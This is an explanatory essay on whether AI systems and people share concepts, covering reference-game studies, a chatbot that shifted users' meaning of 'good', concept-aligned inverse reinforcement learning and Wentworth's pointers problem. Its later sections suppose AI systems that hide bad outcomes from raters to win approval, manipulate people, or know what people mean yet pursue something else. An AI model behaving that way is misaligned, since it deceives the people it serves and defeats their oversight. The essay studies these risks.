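Some errors had causes other than differences in meaning. In later rounds the AI director sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which would confuse any partner. But it also kept introducing new words when it could have reused ones that had worked. Pairs in which a person directed an AI needed far more words and turns than any others.

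The reasoning setting may explain much of the decline in the AI pairs. With reasoning on, pairs of GPT-5.2 copies got 92% to 100% of the baskets right in the last round. But Zeng and colleagues ran each of these extra tests only once or twice, and still saw no steady improvement. They also paired GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Whichever model directed, the pair got only half of the baskets right in the last round. If this result holds up, some of the trouble in mixed pairs comes from pairing any two different systems, not just a person with a machine.

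Two copies of a model may do well together without forming conceptual pacts. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies with 42 human pairs in another tangram game. The AI pairs succeeded in 95% of rounds, and partners used much of the same wording. Two people who had agreed to call a shape "the dinosaur" would also share wording, so the researchers had to check whether GPT-5's wording depended on its partner.

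To do this, they made up pairs that had never talked. They combined a round from one real pair with a round from another in which the partners described the same figure at a similar stage of the game. If shared wording comes from an agreement between partners, it should mostly disappear in the made-up pairs. It did for people, who shared wording in about one turn in five in the real pairs and rarely in the made-up ones. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both kinds of pair.

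Each copy of GPT-5 therefore seems to have described the figures much as it would have to any other copy. The test is less sensitive for GPT-5 than for people, because its turns were about eight times as long and almost certain to contain some shared words. The AI games were also shorter, so the players had fewer chances to agree on a name. Still, people cut their descriptions to about 30% of their original length, while GPT-5's stayed at around 90%. Two copies can succeed without a pact because they start with the same conceptions and can process long descriptions easily. A person working with GPT-5 doesn't start with the same conceptions as the model and can't process long descriptions as easily.

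How well a person and an AI work together also depends on the particular AI. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes a cooperative card game in which people received hints from one of three AI partners, drawn at random for each game. When people played a card as their next action after a hint, the play failed 31% of the time with one AI and about 8% of the time with each of the others. The tangram and basket games used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

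### When people adopt the system's meaning

A conversation can also end in agreement because the person has changed what she means. Habibi, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *What Do You Mean?*, asked 20 people to suggest a "good activity" for a friend's last day in San Francisco. A scripted chatbot proposed that a good activity was a thrilling one, and 15 people agreed. It then told them the friend loved baking and that a local bakery was offering a sourdough class, which wouldn't be thrilling. Twelve of the 15 chose the class.

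Habibi and colleagues take this as evidence that the meaning of "good" shifted, though they allow that only the participants' interpretation may have changed. A simpler explanation is that, as with Pia's painted leaves, the situation may have changed while each person's concept stayed the same. Anyone who learns that a friend loves baking has a new reason to choose a baking class, no matter who tells them. The chatbot gave participants no such reason when it suggested that a memorable party is a crowded one, and all 20 rejected the suggestion.

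In a second study, 16 people talked more freely with a language model. One began by describing a memorable party as a celebration of an achievement. After the model suggested parties for other people, this participant came to think that a welcoming atmosphere mattered too. But four of the 11 people who completed the final survey felt that the model hadn't kept track of what they meant.

Neither study included a human partner for comparison, and friends also influence each other's ideas of a good party. But the results show why agreement at the end of a conversation is weak evidence that a system understood what someone originally meant. If the camp organiser ends up happy with the cartoons, she may have adopted the system's idea of what appeals to a five-year-old.

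### Whether concepts must come before values

A system that acts for someone has to work out what that person cares about. AI researchers call the task of making systems act on human values "value alignment". In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values. A child who lacks the concept of volume may disagree with an adult about how to divide the juice, even if both want to be fair. Rane and colleagues also attribute a pedestrian's death to a self-driving Uber car's failure to understand that people cross the road away from crosswalks. A car that is meant to avoid people crossing the road can't do so if it doesn't recognise that someone is crossing.

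An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), works out part of this argument mathematically for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people want from what they do. In the paper's example, Alice wants coffee and would much rather go to a bakery than a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a certain building. The building is unlocked, but Alice doesn't know this, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant.

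The usual method infers Alice's preferences, R, from her path, ζ:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

P(R) is how likely those preferences seemed beforehand, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The method assumes that Alice planned her route with an accurate picture of the city, so it concludes that she prefers fast food. Rane and colleagues' version also infers T̃, her own picture of how she can get around:

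P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Suppose an observer first thinks that Alice is equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to know or not know about the unlocked building. That gives four equally likely combinations. Her trip to the fast-food restaurant rules out only the one in which she prefers the bakery and knows about the building. She prefers the bakery in one of the remaining three, so the chance that she prefers it falls only from 1/2 to 1/3. If she later goes to a bakery that she can reach from the street, the observer can conclude that she preferred the bakery all along.

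Rane and colleagues tested both methods on simulated travellers in three mazes. One traveller overlooked the shortcuts and so reached his preferred goal in only one maze. The usual method inferred the wrong goal with high confidence, while the new one inferred the right goal, as did 70% of the 100 people who saw the same paths. The researchers also derived an upper limit on how much worse a program can do by ignoring the person's picture of the world. The limit is higher when that picture is less accurate and when the rewards are larger.

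These results support a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. Alice has the concept of an unlocked building and lacks only a belief about this one. The successful program also didn't share the traveller's picture of the maze, since it had information about the shortcuts and inferred that he didn't. It needed an accurate model of his conception, which it could have without representing the maze as he did. The researchers had also told it in advance which feature people might overlook, whereas someone in a real city could be overlooking almost anything.

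### The pointers problem

An AI system has a harder time modeling a person's picture of the world when that picture contains things the system's own doesn't. John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He observes that people mostly care about things they infer rather than sense directly. For example, a mother wants her child to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied if he only looked happy.

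Wentworth imagines a person who chooses actions to maximize E[u(X)]. X stands for the things in her model of the world, u measures how much she values each state they could be in, and E is the average over the states she considers possible. Because X belongs to her model, a system built to help her has to find out what X corresponds to in the world or in its own model. Wentworth calls the person's concepts pointers because they seem to her to point to real things. The pointers problem is to work out which things, if any, they point to.

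Asking a person for ratings doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a system asks her to rank pictures of possible futures. One future contains a genocide in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so she ranks that future as highly as the others. If she gives low ranks only to futures with mass graves in the news, the system may learn to keep genocides out of the news. She may also never find out whether she got what she wanted. In a later review of his essay, Wentworth imagines someone who pays to have their name engraved on a plaque on a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If the engraver left the name off, the customer might never know, but would still care.

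People may also care about things that don't exist. Suppose someone wants the ghosts in her house to be happy. An AI system that uses her model of the world will make bad predictions, but if it uses a better model, nothing in that model will correspond to what she cares about.

Externalism helps with part of this problem. If her word "tree" refers to trees whatever she believes about them, the system can study trees themselves and protect them. Wentworth accepts that even a system with a very different model could recognise trees, since examining one tree tells you something about others. But someone still has to make this pattern among trees the system's goal, and for ghosts there is no such pattern to find.

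Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, points out in another review of *The Pointers Problem* that people learn, so they can change their models of the world. She suggests defining a person's values over a rough outline of the world that many more detailed theories could fill in. This seems right for water. People wanted clean water before anyone knew it was H₂O, and the discovery didn't leave them wanting something that doesn't exist. It is less clear what would fill in the outline for someone who discovers that there are no ghosts.

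### Extending concepts to new cases

Two concepts can also match in every familiar case and differ in a new one. For example, two programs might classify familiar birds and mammals the same way but classify a platypus differently. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, considers what this means for AI in an essay on what he calls "human-like philosophy". Philosophers often propose an account of a concept, such as knowledge, and test it on unusual cases. If the account conflicts with people's intuitions, they revise one or the other. AI systems will have to do something similar with cases unlike any in their training.

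Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend human concepts. For example, whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments may depend on how someone extends their existing moral views. People could still care a great deal that an AI extends their concepts in a way they would endorse, and they might disagree about which way that is.

An AI's concepts don't have to match people's exactly. Two people with slightly different concepts of honesty can both be honest enough in practice, and so might an AI with a somewhat inhuman concept that Carlsmith calls "schmonesty". Seeing that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives doesn't require subtle philosophy. When a well-behaved system is unsure about a harder case, it can often ask.

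Manipulation worries him more. A very capable AI could influence people in ways they don't understand, so it would have to judge for itself which kinds of influence count as manipulation. People might disagree even about simple cases. Habibi and colleagues' chatbot changed people's plans by telling them what it had seen on a friend's social media page, which some would find helpful and others intrusive. Asking people whether an AI has manipulated them isn't reliable, because the manipulation may have affected their answers.

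### Knowing what people mean and acting on it

A common reply to these worries is that a capable system can model what people mean without thinking in their terms. A historian can tell you what an eighteenth-century chemist would have said about phlogiston without believing in it. Carlsmith likewise expects a superintelligent AI to know how people would extend their concepts. The program that worked out what the traveller in the maze wanted provides some support for this reply, but the tangram games show that earlier models were not yet good at modelling what people mean.

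But a system can predict well how people will respond to words without having learned what the words refer to. It might predict exactly which posters the camp organiser will call "appealing" while having learned very little about five-year-olds. It could also predict how she would rank every picture of the future and still have no reason to mention the genocide that the pictures leave out.

Even a system that knows what people mean may not act on it. A swindler knows what his customers mean by "a safe investment" and uses this knowledge to sell them something else. Carlsmith therefore worries more about whether advanced AIs will be disposed to apply people's concepts as people would than about whether they will be able to. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) argues that if people used a perfect model of human judgment to choose between options, they would get the options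 that look best to people, which may not be the best ones. They would still need a way to tell the system to do what they would want.

People and AI systems may therefore be able to share values without first sharing concepts, contrary to what Rane and colleagues claim. A system does need some way of representing what people care about, because it can't pursue something it can't represent. It also needs goals about those things, and a goal of winning people's approval is a poor substitute when people can't check the results. The camp organiser can hang her poster in a hallway and see whether any five-year-olds stop to look, but the customer who paid for a name on the spacecraft has no similar way to check the result.
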